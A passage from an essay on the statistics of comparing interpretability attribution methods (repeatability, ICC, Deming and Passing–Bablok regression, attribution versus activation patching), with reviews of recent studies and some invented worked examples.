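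For two normal distributions with the same SD, their formula gives the threshold distance of 0.9 when the average scores are about 2.67 within-item SDs apart, close to the 2.77 of the repeatability coefficient. If the errors are independent, a single run would then put the two features in the wrong order about 3% of the time.

SHAP gave almost identical scores in every run on two of the datasets because it used enough samples. On the other two, when the methods explained a random forest, LIME's k was at least as high as SHAP's for 36% and 16% of predictions. These results are for one sampling budget, and a larger budget would reduce the random error of either method.

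### A repeatable method can be meaningless

A method could ignore the model and score the patient's symptoms in alphabetical order, with fatigue at 1, headache at 2 and sneezing at 3. It would give the same scores on every run, so its within-item SD would be zero. It would also separate all three features perfectly, making it 3-stable, the maximum. It would therefore beat LIME on every measure of repeatability, even though its scores would contain no information about why the model predicted flu.

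Conti and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, which can reach its maximum when a method's scores are arbitrary but distinct constants. Conversely, a method that is right on average can have a low k when two features matter almost equally, because their scores overlap.

Poor repeatability is also the easier fault to fix. Averaging 25 independent runs reduces the random error to a fifth, but averaging cannot make the alphabetical scores depend on the model.

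### Different prompts are different measurements

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how patching effects vary between prompts in GPT-2 small. They computed the exact effect of every connection on each prompt, then divided the standard deviation across prompts by the average effect. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, was often close to 0.5, and for attribution patching it often exceeded 1. They concluded that a component's effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property".

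But the exact effect does not vary when the prompt and its corrupted counterpart stay the same, as they also say. When a connection matters more for one prompt than for another, the measurand has changed, so the difference does not show that activation patching is unreliable. Similarly, a difference in blood pressure between two people does not show that the cuff is faulty.

Variation between prompts becomes a source of error when the quantity being measured is a connection's average effect over all prompts for a task. A researcher can test only a sample of prompts, and the standard error of the average is the SD divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With a coefficient of variation of 0.5, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the average effect, while a coefficient of 1 requires 400 prompts for the same precision.

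Méloux and colleagues attribute the higher coefficient for attribution patching to noise from the approximation, but this error is not random, since attribution patching makes the same mistake each time it runs on the same prompt. They also report that its scores generally have a lower SD than the exact effects. The coefficient is still higher because it divides the SD by the average score, which is lower by a larger proportion.

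Small changes in the scores can change which connections enter a circuit. The researchers drew 100 new datasets by sampling their prompts with replacement, found a circuit from each, and compared the circuits with the Jaccard index. This index is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average index over three models and three tasks was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. The index was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

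Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average Jaccard index above 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable. A value of 0.8 corresponds to two circuits of equal size sharing 89% of their connections. Like top-k overlap, the index does not measure how close the excluded connections came to being included. Its value can therefore be the same whether two circuits differ only in connections near the cut-off, which hardly affect the output, or in the most important ones.

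### When two analysts choose different settings

The settings can matter more than the sample of prompts. In one comparison, Méloux and colleagues kept the task and model the same but changed how they combined scores across prompts and what they patched in. One combination gave a circuit of 28 connections and the other a circuit of 10, with only three in common. Yet each circuit failed to reproduce the full model's answers on roughly 20% of inputs.

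*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) tested such choices on a larger scale. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems reach their decisions, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would write the same thing. The test used GPT-2 small on a task in which the model must identify who receives an object in a sentence. Mahale varied seven choices, including the method for finding the circuit, what replaced the removed activations, and the metric for evaluating the circuit. Every option came from a published implementation.

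A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which part of the network dominates (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement. The flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements, was 0.73. The most common statement, from 41% of the combinations, placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, placed it in late layers.

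| What stays the same | Flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.732 | – |
| Evaluation metric | 0.594 | 0.138 |
| What replaces removed activations | 0.701 | 0.030 |
| Method for finding the circuit | 0.702 | 0.030 |
| Sample of prompts | 0.731 | 0.001 |
| Size of the circuit | 0.275 | 0.457 |

Using the same metric reduces disagreement more than matching any other single choice, but the statements still differ in most pairs. Circuit size has a much larger effect. Size results from the seven choices, because each combination keeps every connection that passes its threshold. Much of the flipping therefore comes from comparing small circuits with large ones. At a fixed size, the discovered circuits gave more consistent statements than random circuits, which had a flip rate of 0.42.

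Mahale calls the sample of prompts the "seed", so the reduction of 0.001 does not measure random error in an attribution method. It also does not show that the sample of prompts has little effect. With six other choices still varying, most pairs of statements would differ anyway, so fixing a seventh can't reduce disagreement much. Measuring the separate effect of the prompts would require varying them while keeping everything else the same.

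The flip rate of 0.73 is also specific to this set of combinations. Over half of them produced no circuit, with the share ranging from under 1% for one metric to 78% for another. One of the four metrics therefore supplied 52% of the surviving statements. Real analysts would not choose metrics in those proportions, and the study covers only one model and one task. Still, it shows that reasonable, published settings can lead to contradictory conclusions, which a study of repeatability alone would not reveal.

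### The intraclass correlation

Many researchers summarise repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

It is close to 1 when repeated scores for an item vary much less than scores vary between items, and near 0 when random error is much larger than the differences between items. Like Pearson's r and Lin's coefficient, it depends on the spread of the items as well as on the error.

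*The intra- and inter-day repeatability of corneal densitometry measurements* reports that, in healthy eyes, the front and back layers of the central cornea had almost the same repeatability coefficient (1.11 and 1.09) but different ICCs (0.99 and 0.93). The ICC was higher at the front because people differed more there, with an SD of 4.4 against 1.4 at the back. *A New View of Statistics*, a guide for sports scientists, suggests combining the error from one study with the spread in another group to predict the ICC in that group.

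The same effect can determine whether a score passes a reliability test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studies automated explanations of the features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into simpler patterns. One language model describes each feature, and another scores how well the description predicts when the feature is active. These scores rate explanations and are not attribution scores, but the problem of repeatability is the same.

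They varied the text collection, the random draw of example texts, the model that writes the explanation, and the wording of the explanation. Detection, one of their four scores, measures how well the second model distinguishes texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. A score of 0.5 is expected by chance, and the maximum is 1. For the small model Pythia-160M, the ICC for detection was 0.18 across random draws, which is poor by their guideline, and 0.82 across paraphrases of the explanation, which is good.

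Combining these ICCs with the SDs that the study reports gives the approximate size of the errors:

| What changed | SD between features | SD within features | Repeatability coefficient | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of example texts | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

A feature's score moved about as much when the wording changed as when the example texts changed. The ICCs differ because the features' scores were spread four times as widely in the paraphrase experiment, so the difference is not evidence that detection is robust to wording but sensitive to the choice of example texts.

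Detection's low ICC still matters for ranking those features, since an error of 0.05 easily reorders features that differ by 0.02. The draw of texts severely affected another score, simulation, which correlates predicted with actual activations. Its average over all features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across five draws, and its repeatability coefficient is about 1, for a score that can only range from −1 to 1.

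Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check in which an ICC below 0.50 counts as a failure, a threshold taken from Terry Koo and Mae Li's guideline for reliability research. At 0.50, the variance within items equals the variance between them. If the scores are normally distributed, two runs put about a third of all pairs of items in opposite orders. At 0.75, which Koo and Li rate as good, they still reverse 23% of pairs. A threshold of 0.50 is therefore lenient for anyone who uses the ranking.

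No fixed ICC cut-off is suitable for anyone who uses the size of the scores. With a within-item SD of 0.05, a study passes if the SD between its items is at least 0.05 and fails otherwise, regardless of how large a difference the user can tolerate. A researcher could pass by adding items with extreme scores. The cut-offs are also conventions that vary between fields. In the heart-scan study, an ICC counts as poor only below 0.40 and is a secondary measure after the repeatability coefficient. Van der Ben and colleagues accept that lower values may be adequate for some purposes, but reporting the within-item SD alongside the ICC would let readers decide.

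### A design that separates seed, setting and item

To find out where variation comes from, a researcher has to vary each source separately. Van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much each of their choices contributed to the variation, but their model has no term for a choice that affects some features more than others. It therefore can't distinguish a text collection that raises every score equally from one that reorders the features.

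Under the ISO 5725 standard, several laboratories each measure the same material several times. The scatter within laboratories gives the repeatability variance, and the differences between laboratories give the between-laboratory variance. *Statistical Evaluation of Measurement Precision in Linear Dose-Response Relationships via Interlaboratory Studies* (Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki, 2026) applied this idea to five laboratories that tested fluid from rats' lungs. For one enzyme, measured on a logarithmic scale, the variance was 0.12 within laboratories and 1.35 between them, so repeating the test in one laboratory would have missed most of the variation. For total protein, the variance was smaller between laboratories than within them.

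For attribution scores, settings can replace laboratories, and seeds can replace repeated tests. Suppose a researcher wants to know how precisely KernelSHAP scores the contribution of age to income predictions. KernelSHAP fills in absent features from a sample of background rows, so the researcher draws four such samples from the same training data. For each of 40 people and each background sample, the researcher runs KernelSHAP with five new seeds. This takes 800 runs, or about 33 minutes at the 2.5 seconds per explanation that Patel reports.

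Using one feature for many people avoids the constraint that completeness puts on scores within a single explanation. New seeds for every combination keep shared random errors from hiding differences between settings.

An analysis of variance then gives a mean square (MS) for each source. With n people, b background samples and r seeds, the variances are

seed = MS(seed)

person × setting = (MS(person × setting) − MS(seed)) / r

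setting = (MS(setting) − MS(person × setting)) / (n × r)

person = (MS(person) − MS(person × setting)) / (b × r)

The person × setting variance is the part of a setting's effect that differs from person to person. Here are invented results, with scores in percentage points of predicted probability:

| Source | Mean square | Variance | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Person × setting | 3.45 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
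| Setting | 75.45 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Person | 503.45 | 25.00 | 5.0 |

Two runs with the same background sample should differ by less than 2.77 × 0.5, or 1.4 points, about 95% of the time. If two analysts draw their own background samples, the variances for seed, setting and person × setting add up to 1.25, which raises the 95% limit to 3.1 points. More KernelSHAP samples would reduce only the seed variance, and a larger background sample should reduce the rest.

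The ICC for single runs with different background samples is 25 / 26.25, or 0.95. In a group of people whose scores had an SD of 1 point instead of 5, the same errors would give an ICC of 0.44, below the 0.50 threshold.

Four background samples give a poor estimate of the variance between settings, because the estimate has only three degrees of freedom. Ten samples with two seeds each would take the same 800 runs and estimate it better. The settings should also be interchangeable attempts at one measurand, as random background samples are. If some runs explained a logit and others a probability, the error would include a difference in measurand. Regression methods that allow for error in both sets of scores require the separate variances, which can also inform the choice of tolerance.

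Activation patching needs a simpler version of the design, with components as items and prompts in place of settings. Rerunning a prompt gives the same score, so one run per prompt is enough. The component × prompt variance therefore contains no random error and measures only how much the components' effects differ from prompt to prompt. Dividing it by the number of prompts shows how precisely the study estimates each component's average effect relative to the others.

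## Constant and proportional bias: attribution patching against activation patching

Random error explains only part of the difference between two methods. The rest is bias, and a regression line can divide it into a constant part and a proportional part. The model is

method B = a + b × method A + error

The intercept a is 0 if there is no constant bias, and the slope b is 1 if there is no proportional bias. If attribution patching scored every component 0.05 logits too high, a would be 0.05 and a researcher could subtract it. If it halved every effect, b would be 0.5 and the researcher could double the scores. The error term contains the differences that neither adjustment removes.

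For the eight invented components, an ordinary regression gives

attribution patching = 0.065 + 0.626 × activation patching

The size of each kind of bias in attribution patching depends on which components the researcher includes, because its relationship to activation patching is a curve that flattens as effects get larger. The 95% confidence intervals, from 0.03 to 0.10 for the intercept and from 0.57 to 0.68 for the slope, suggest that it has both kinds. But an intercept of 0.065 implies that a component with no effect would score 0.065 logits, and the 92 inactive components in the larger version of the example score about zero. With all 100 components in the regression, the intercept drops to 0.002 and the slope rises to 0.70.

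### Three regressions and their assumptions about error

Ordinary regression picks the line with the smallest squared vertical distances to the points. It treats method A's scores as exact and puts all the error in method B. If method A also has random error, the slope comes out too shallow. In a large sample it is

b × var(true effects) / (var(true effects) + var(error in A))

Suppose that two methods have no proportional bias and that method A's errors have an SD of 0.1 logits. If the true effects have an SD of 0.3, ordinary regression of B on A gives a slope of 0.9. If the true effects' SD is 0.1, the slope is 0.5, and a reader might wrongly conclude that method B halves every effect.

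Deming regression allows for independent errors in both methods. The researcher must supply λ, the variance of method B's errors divided by the variance of method A's, which a repeatability study can provide. The slope is then

b = (u + √(u² + 4λ × cov(A, B)²)) / (2 × cov(A, B)), where u = var(B) − λ × var(A)

When λ is very large, almost all the error is in method B, and the fitted line matches the ordinary regression of B on A. When λ is close to zero, it matches the regression of A on B. When λ = 1, the fit minimises the perpendicular distances from the points to the line.

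The data alone cannot determine λ. Leonard (2011), in *Estimating a bivariate linear relationship*, explains that if the true values and errors are normally distributed, the model has six unknown parameters, but the data give only five statistics for estimating them (two means, two variances and a covariance). A range of slopes therefore fits equally well, and collecting more pairs does not narrow it to a single value.

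The range can be wide enough to change a conclusion. In Leonard's example of 40 elliptical galaxies, astronomers wanted to know how steeply brightness rises with the spread of the stars' velocities. Theories predicted slopes of 2, 3 or 4. Regressing brightness on velocity spread gave 2.4, while regressing velocity spread on brightness gave a line with a slope of 5.4. Leonard's method, which treats both variables the same way, gave a 95% interval from 1.8 to 6.1.

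Heinrich Passing and Wolfgang Bablok proposed a third regression in 1983 for comparing laboratory methods. It calculates the slope between every two points and takes the median, shifted so that the fitted line is the same whichever method is on the horizontal axis. A few outliers therefore hardly affect it, and the errors need not be normally distributed. But the relationship must be a straight line, and the two methods' errors must have similar distributions, with sizes in proportion to the slope. If the slope b is 0.5, method B's errors should be about half as large as method A's.

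The choice of regression hardly changes the slope for the eight components. It is 0.626 by ordinary regression, 0.628 by Deming regression with λ = 1, and 0.629 by Passing–Bablok regression. Regressing activation patching on attribution patching instead gives a line with a slope of 0.631 on the same axes. The slopes are this close because the correlation is 0.996, which leaves little error to divide between the two patching methods.

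Passing–Bablok regression works badly when most components are inactive. In the network of 100 components, both components are inactive in 85% of pairs, and the slopes between them are noise. When two methods produce only unrelated noise of equal size, the shifted median of the slopes is about 1, the value that normally indicates no proportional bias. Including the inactive components therefore raises the slope from 0.63 to roughly 0.8 and hides about half of the bias.

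Users of Passing–Bablok regression often call two methods comparable if the confidence interval for the slope contains 1 and the interval for the intercept contains 0. A small or noisy study passes this rule easily, as it does the tests that Silveira and colleagues proposed. The rule also doesn't account for scatter, so two methods could pass it and still differ widely on individual items.

### A slope that comes from error alone

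As Borga's simulations showed, unequal random error can tilt a difference plot even without proportional bias. The tilt follows from simple algebra. Because the cross terms cancel,

cov(B − A, (A + B) / 2) = (var(B) − var(A)) / 2

The plot therefore slopes upwards whenever method B's scores are more spread out than method A's, whatever the reason. If b is 1 and the errors are independent of each other and of the true effects, the true effects contribute equally to both variances and cancel, leaving half the difference between the error variances. Borga derives this result as a special case of a formula for weighted means.

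Suppose the true effects have an SD of 0.3 logits, method A has no error, and method B has errors with an SD of 0.2. The covariance between the difference (B minus A) and the mean score is 0.04 / 2, or 0.02. The variance of the mean score is 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.10, so the plot has a slope of 0.2. Method B is right on average for effects of every size, but the slope makes it seem to exaggerate large effects.

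Plotting the differences against method A instead removes the false slope in this example, since the difference is simply B's error and has no relation to A. But if method A has error of its own, the false trend that Bland and Altman warned about appears, because

cov(B − A, A) = −var(error in A)

If A's errors have an SD of 0.1, this plot would have a slope of −0.1 even if b were 1. J. S. Krouwer nevertheless argued in 2008 for plotting differences against one method alone when that method is a reference method. Borga reconciles the two positions by noting that a reference method usually has much smaller errors than the method under test.

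Borga also applied the precision-weighted mean to Bland and Altman's blood-pressure data. The variance of repeated readings was 37.4 for a human observer and 83.1 for an automatic monitor. The slope was −0.07 in the ordinary plot and 0.01 in the weighted one. Both confidence intervals included zero, so the example illustrates the adjustment but does not prove that it was needed.

Neither kind of patching has random error on fixed prompts, but attribution patching has an approximation error that varies from component to component and acts as the error term. Because only attribution patching has this error, the differences between the two methods should be plotted against the activation patching scores. For the eight components, this plot has a slope of −0.37. The sloping limits were based on a slope of −0.46, which came from plotting the differences against the mean of the two scores.

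### Does attribution patching double effects or halve them?

Syed and colleagues compared the two kinds of patching on the connections of a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. They found a "fairly weak correlation", with an R² (the square of Pearson's r) of 0.27, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. They concluded that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are.

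The conclusion that attribution patching roughly doubles effects depends on which method is on the horizontal axis. The text describes a plot of attribution patching scores against activation patching scores, which by convention would put attribution patching on the vertical axis. A slope of 0.531 would then mean that attribution patching roughly halves effects. It doubles them only if it is on the horizontal axis, where an attribution patching score of 1 would correspond to an actual effect of about 0.53. Attribution patching is more likely to be on the horizontal axis, because the paper identifies an outlier as the rightmost point in the plot and says that attribution patching overestimates its effect.

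The paper does not give the opposite regression, but its slope can be calculated from the published figures. The two ordinary least-squares slopes for any set of pairs multiply to R², so the slope of attribution patching on activation patching is 0.27 / 0.531, or 0.51. This assumes that the paper's "line of best fit", which it does not describe further, is an ordinary least-squares line with an intercept. By the same reasoning that led to doubling, a slope of 0.51 would mean that attribution patching halves effects.

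Both slopes are well below 1 because the correlation is weak. Similarly, very tall fathers tend to have shorter sons, and very tall sons tend to have shorter fathers, even if neither generation is taller overall. The ratio of the two methods' SDs is 0.531 / √0.27, or 1.02, so their scores have nearly the same spread.

The same published figures are compatible with very different proportional biases, depending on where the error lies:

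| Assumption | Slope of attribution patching on activation patching |
|---|---|
| All the error is in attribution patching | 0.51 |
| The errors are equally large | 0.96 |
| All the error is in activation patching | 1.88 |

Only the last row supports doubling, and it assumes that all the error is in the reference method. The first row is appropriate here, so attribution patching gave, on average, about half the actual effect when each method's scores are measured from their own average. If the axes are the other way round, the published 0.531 is already the right slope, and the conclusion is the same.

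The regression that Syed and colleagues probably used serves a different purpose, which is to estimate the actual effect from an attribution patching score alone. For that purpose, 0.531 is the right slope, so a score 1 logit above average suggests an effect about 0.53 logits above average. It can be true both that high scores are usually too high and that large effects usually get scores that are too low.

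The scatter matters more than either slope. From the same figures, the SD of the differences between the methods is 97% of the SD of the actual effects. Giving every connection the same score would raise this only to 100%, and adjusting the attribution patching scores with the best-fitting line would lower it only to 85%. An ordinary difference plot would show almost no proportional bias, because the two methods' scores have almost equal spread. Its slope would be about −0.03, compared with −0.49 when the differences are plotted against the activation patching scores.

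A few outliers may have strongly influenced the fit. For the rightmost point, Syed and colleagues moved the connection's activation gradually from its original value to its replacement and recorded the output at each step. The output rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so an estimate based on the initial slope was too high. They found the same shape for other outliers, all of which were connections from the model's embeddings, the numerical codes for each word and its position. They suggest that a mixture of two embeddings is unlike the model's normal inputs. Outliers like these would lower both R² and the slope of activation patching on attribution patching.

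The paper's notation also leaves some doubt about whether the plotted scores keep their signs. Its formula for the activation patching score takes an absolute value, but its formula for the attribution patching score does not. If the plot followed the formulas literally, a connection with a score of −0.3 under both methods would appear at +0.3 on the activation patching axis and −0.3 on the attribution patching axis, lowering the correlation even though the methods agree.

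Even so, attribution patching recovered the known circuits better than the main activation-patching algorithm of the time on two of three tasks. Its scores can identify many of the right connections even when they poorly estimate the size of each connection's effect.

### Why the estimate can be too high or too low

Attribution patching uses only the first term of a Taylor series, which approximates a curve by its slope, then its curvature, and so on. If x is a component's activation, δ is the change that patching makes to it, and M is the output measure, then

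M(x + δ) − M(x) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here g is the gradient at x, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Activation patching measures the left side, while attribution patching calculates only the g·δ term on the right.

The omitted terms can have either sign. For example, an attention weight controls how much a head draws on a given word, and the model computes it from a raw score with a function that keeps it between 0 and 1. Suppose patching an earlier component raises that raw score by 4.6 and leaves the scores for all other words unchanged.

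| Starting weight | Actual change | Estimate from the starting gradient | Estimate from the halfway gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.49 | +0.05 | +0.38 |
| 0.50 | +0.49 | +1.15 | +0.38 |

The true change is the same in both rows. At a starting weight of 0.01, the gradient is close to zero, and the linear estimate is about a tenth of the true change. At 0.50, the gradient is at its steepest, and the estimate is more than twice the true change, which would put the weight above its maximum of 1. The estimate's error for a component therefore depends on the state of the later parts of the network it feeds into.

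Gradients taken halfway between the two activations give much better estimates in this example. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), which compares patching a whole activation with patching a learned part of it, similarly found that an estimate from midpoint gradients came close to the true effect at the model's readout. Attribution patching uses the gradient at the starting point because one backward pass is then enough for every component.

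In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang tested whether the curvature comes from the patched component or from the network after it. For individual neurons, they compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the final output. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

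### Errors by model and task

Zhang and Wang then measured the error of attribution patching on attention heads in six language models. They used three tasks: working out who receives an object in a sentence, completing a year so that a war ends after it began, and recalling facts. The table shows their top-five error as a percentage of the range of effects. The number after each arrow is the error after they corrected for curvature.

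| Model | Recipient | Year | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18 → 3 | 44 → 23 | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22 → 18 | 36 → 21 | 69 → 64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 → 3 | – | 42 → 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17 → 7 | 7 → 1 | 52 → 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 → 4 | 20 → 7 | 53 → 49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 61 → 57 |

Before correction, the error ranges from 7% to 69%. It varies more between tasks than between models, and larger models do not have consistently smaller errors. An adjustment estimated on one task is therefore unlikely to suit another, even in the same model.

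The correction adds the second Taylor term, ½ δᵀHδ. Computing the full Hessian H would take far too much computation, but a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly, and the calculation takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. When the change in activation is large, a single correction can overshoot. For Pythia-410M on the recipient task, it raised the error from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang therefore split the change into several smaller steps and correct each one. The table uses five steps, except for Gemma-2-2B on the year task, where it uses one.

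The correction works well on the recipient task in most models but hardly helps with facts. Curvature may not be the main cause of the remaining error. Zhang and Wang also tested a version of Integrated Gradients that averages a head's gradient along the path between its two activations. With enough steps, the result must equal the exact activation patching effect. But for Pythia-410M on the recipient task, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. This suggests a different problem, such as the exact scores and the gradients corresponding to different interventions. The figures in the table may therefore overstate the error from the Taylor approximation.

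On the recipient task, for example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11) had an actual effect of 0.765 on the log-probability of the right answer, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174, too low by a factor of 4.4, and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads by this estimate would have left it out. One correction for curvature raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

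Across the task, the correction raised the overlap with activation patching's top 10 heads from 80% to 90%, and with its top 20 from 95% to 100%. Kendall's coefficient over all 144 heads stayed at about 0.57. The correction helped with a few important heads near the cut-off but left the order of the others about as uncertain as before.

Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to find heads like L4H11 without running activation patching. A ratio near zero means the estimate is probably sound, and a ratio near 1 means curvature could double it or cancel it. The ratio for L4H11 was 1.32. In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

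### Calibration with a few exact measurements

Laboratories often calibrate an instrument by measuring a few samples with known values. Zhang, Minxing Zheng and Wang do something similar in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Their method, Guided-AP, runs activation patching on a small share of components, calculates attribution patching's error on each, and uses these errors to correct the estimates for the remaining components. They propose one version for a single prompt and another for many.

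The single-prompt version assumes that many components in a layer have errors in the same direction. It allows 256 exact measurements per layer and works as follows:

1. Sort the layer's neurons by the size of their attribution patching scores and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Measure eight neurons from each group with activation patching, for a total of 64.
3. Add the median error of these 64 neurons to the score of every unmeasured neuron.
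4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest scores, and use their exact values.

In terms of the regression model, this estimates a constant bias for each prompt and layer and keeps the slope at 1. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, it reduced the mean absolute error on three tasks by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure the largest scores exactly. The reduction was 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

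These percentages are reductions in an error that was already small. On a subset of the Gemma prompts, the total absolute error of uncorrected attribution patching was 1.4–1.8% of the total absolute effect, and Guided-AP lowered it to 0.7–1.2%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction would rarely change a circuit.

The choice of calibration sample matters as much here as in a laboratory. When the median error came from the neurons with the largest scores instead of a representative sample, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings. The median also worked better than the mean in all nine, because a few neurons have very large errors that distort the mean. The errors do not always share a direction. In Gemma, at least three quarters of them had the same sign in only 43% to 51% of the combinations of prompt and layer.

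A component's error tends to recur across prompts, so the version for many prompts corrects each component separately. The researchers made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts for each model and task, then averaged the errors for each attention head. They added this average to the head's mean attribution patching score on 100 new prompts, without running activation patching on them. Heads with no calibration measurements kept their original scores.

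| Task | Change in error, Qwen3-8B | Change in error, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | −75% | −79% |
| Matching a verb to its subject | −19% | −25% |
| Identifying the recipient | +5% | +52% |

The gains on facts are large, even though the researchers had measured only 13% and 18% of the heads. A few heads evidently caused most of the error consistently. The gains on verbs were not statistically established. On the recipient task, the correction clearly made Qwen2.5-7B's scores worse.

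The researchers attribute that failure to selection bias. They chose calibration measurements by the size of the attribution patching score, so they tended to measure a head on prompts where its score was unusually high. The head's average error on those prompts may differ from its average over all prompts. They prove that adding a constant helps only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice its size. A random sample of prompts for each head would be a safer basis for the correction, although it would use more measurements on heads with little effect.

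Calibration also takes computing time, so it is worthwhile only in a large enough study. For the average scores, the researchers project that this means between about 500 and 2,700 prompts in the settings where the correction helps. In a shorter study, it is better to use the computing time for exact measurements. But using the same 1,600 calibration measurements to estimate the heads' average effects directly gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using them to correct attribution patching.

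### When one slope is enough

Neither version of Guided-AP corrects scores with a slope. A single slope would be enough if the omitted Taylor terms were the same fraction of the estimate for every component, because attribution patching would then be wrong by a constant factor, and dividing by that factor would correct it.

The GPT-2 results do not fit this pattern. L4H11's estimate has to be multiplied by 4.4, but on the same task, with activations taken from other prompts, the median error across heads and prompts was only 4.9%. No single factor would correct both L4H11 and the typical head. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number would also leave L4H11 in 27th place.

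Attribution patching can also get the sign of an effect wrong. When Wulff and Cangelosi changed a direction in the robot's instruction, activation patching found a negative effect in the π0.5 model, but attribution patching predicted a positive effect, the largest for any type of change they tested. Rescaling the scores by a positive slope cannot correct the sign, and a negative slope would reverse the scores that already had the right sign.

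One slope can still be adequate for a particular model, task and set of components. To check, a researcher can run activation patching on a random sample of those components, plot the differences between the two methods against the activation patching scores, and see whether the points follow a straight line with scatter smaller than the tolerance. The researcher should then test the slope on components not used to estimate it. If the scatter is too large, as it was for the documentation task, it is better to run activation patching on every component whose exact effect matters.

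## Comparing methods when no gold standard exists

Activation patching carries out the intervention whose effect attribution patching estimates, so any difference between their results can be treated as error in attribution patching. For most pairs of attribution methods, nobody knows beforehand which one is wrong. Researchers can sometimes compute the true scores, as with exact Shapley values for certain models. They can also train a network to carry out a known algorithm, so they know which components perform the task. Usually, though, they have only a reference method that other researchers respect.

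### When the true scores can be computed

An exact Shapley value accounts for every combination of the other features. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so direct calculation soon becomes infeasible. The structure of some models allows a faster exact calculation, and researchers can use the results to check KernelSHAP's estimates.

Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, compared KernelSHAP with shortcuts designed for particular types of model. Their models predict whether a molecule acts on a given protein from 2,048 yes-or-no features, which record the groups of atoms the molecule contains. For each of ten proteins, they trained a random forest, a neural network and two support vector machines (SVMs), which classify a molecule by its similarity to known ones. They then scored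 the features with both KernelSHAP and the shortcut for that type of model.

| Model | Second method | Exact Shapley values? | Correlation with KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | TreeSHAP | Yes, if features are independent | 0.97 |
| Neural network | DeepSHAP | No | Low |
| SVM, radial basis version | SVERAD | Yes | Low |
| SVM, Tanimoto version | SVETA | Yes | Low |

Lamens and Bajorath concluded that alternative explanations showed little agreement, even though every method computes or approximates Shapley values. They suggest that KernelSHAP may have used too few samples to produce stable scores.

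That may be part of the reason, but the two SVM comparisons also mix different measurands. SVERAD and SVETA give their values on a logit scale, which the study does not report for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP also fills in absent features from background data, while the two exact methods work from the similarity between molecules and may treat absent features differently. The random forest is the cleanest test because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both fill in absent features from background data, and the correlation was high there. Running KernelSHAP on the SVMs' logits with more and more samples would help separate the two explanations, because only the sampling error would shrink.

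Even a correlation of 0.97 does not show how large the errors are. TreeSHAP concentrated more of the total on a few key features than KernelSHAP did, and the difference was statistically significant. With exact values available, the researchers could have subtracted them from the KernelSHAP scores and reported the bias and spread of the errors.

Lamens and Bajorath also removed features from least to most important and retrained the models on the rest. Accuracy held up until they had removed about 2,000 of the 2,048 features, whereas removing features at random lowered it much sooner. KernelSHAP and the model-specific methods were about equally useful for choosing which features to keep, even though their feature scores differed greatly.

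### Networks with a built-in circuit

Nobody knows the complete circuit for any task in a large language model, so researchers have built small networks that contain a known circuit. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 such transformers. Their training procedure repeatedly replaces a component's activation with its value on another input. If the component belongs to the intended circuit, the procedure rewards the network for changing its output as the circuit's algorithm predicts; otherwise it penalises any change in the output. They trained the main networks until each passed both tests on every validation example.

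Earlier networks with known circuits came from Tracr, which translates an algorithm directly into a transformer's weights. Most of these weights are zero, unlike those of a normally trained network. InterpBench networks have a much more natural distribution of weights. They also lost accuracy in a more natural pattern than the Tracr networks when Gupta and colleagues removed the components that a circuit-finding algorithm had rejected.

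They then tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which finds circuits by activation patching, did significantly better than attribution patching, which performed poorly. A version of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does, did not differ significantly from ACDC.

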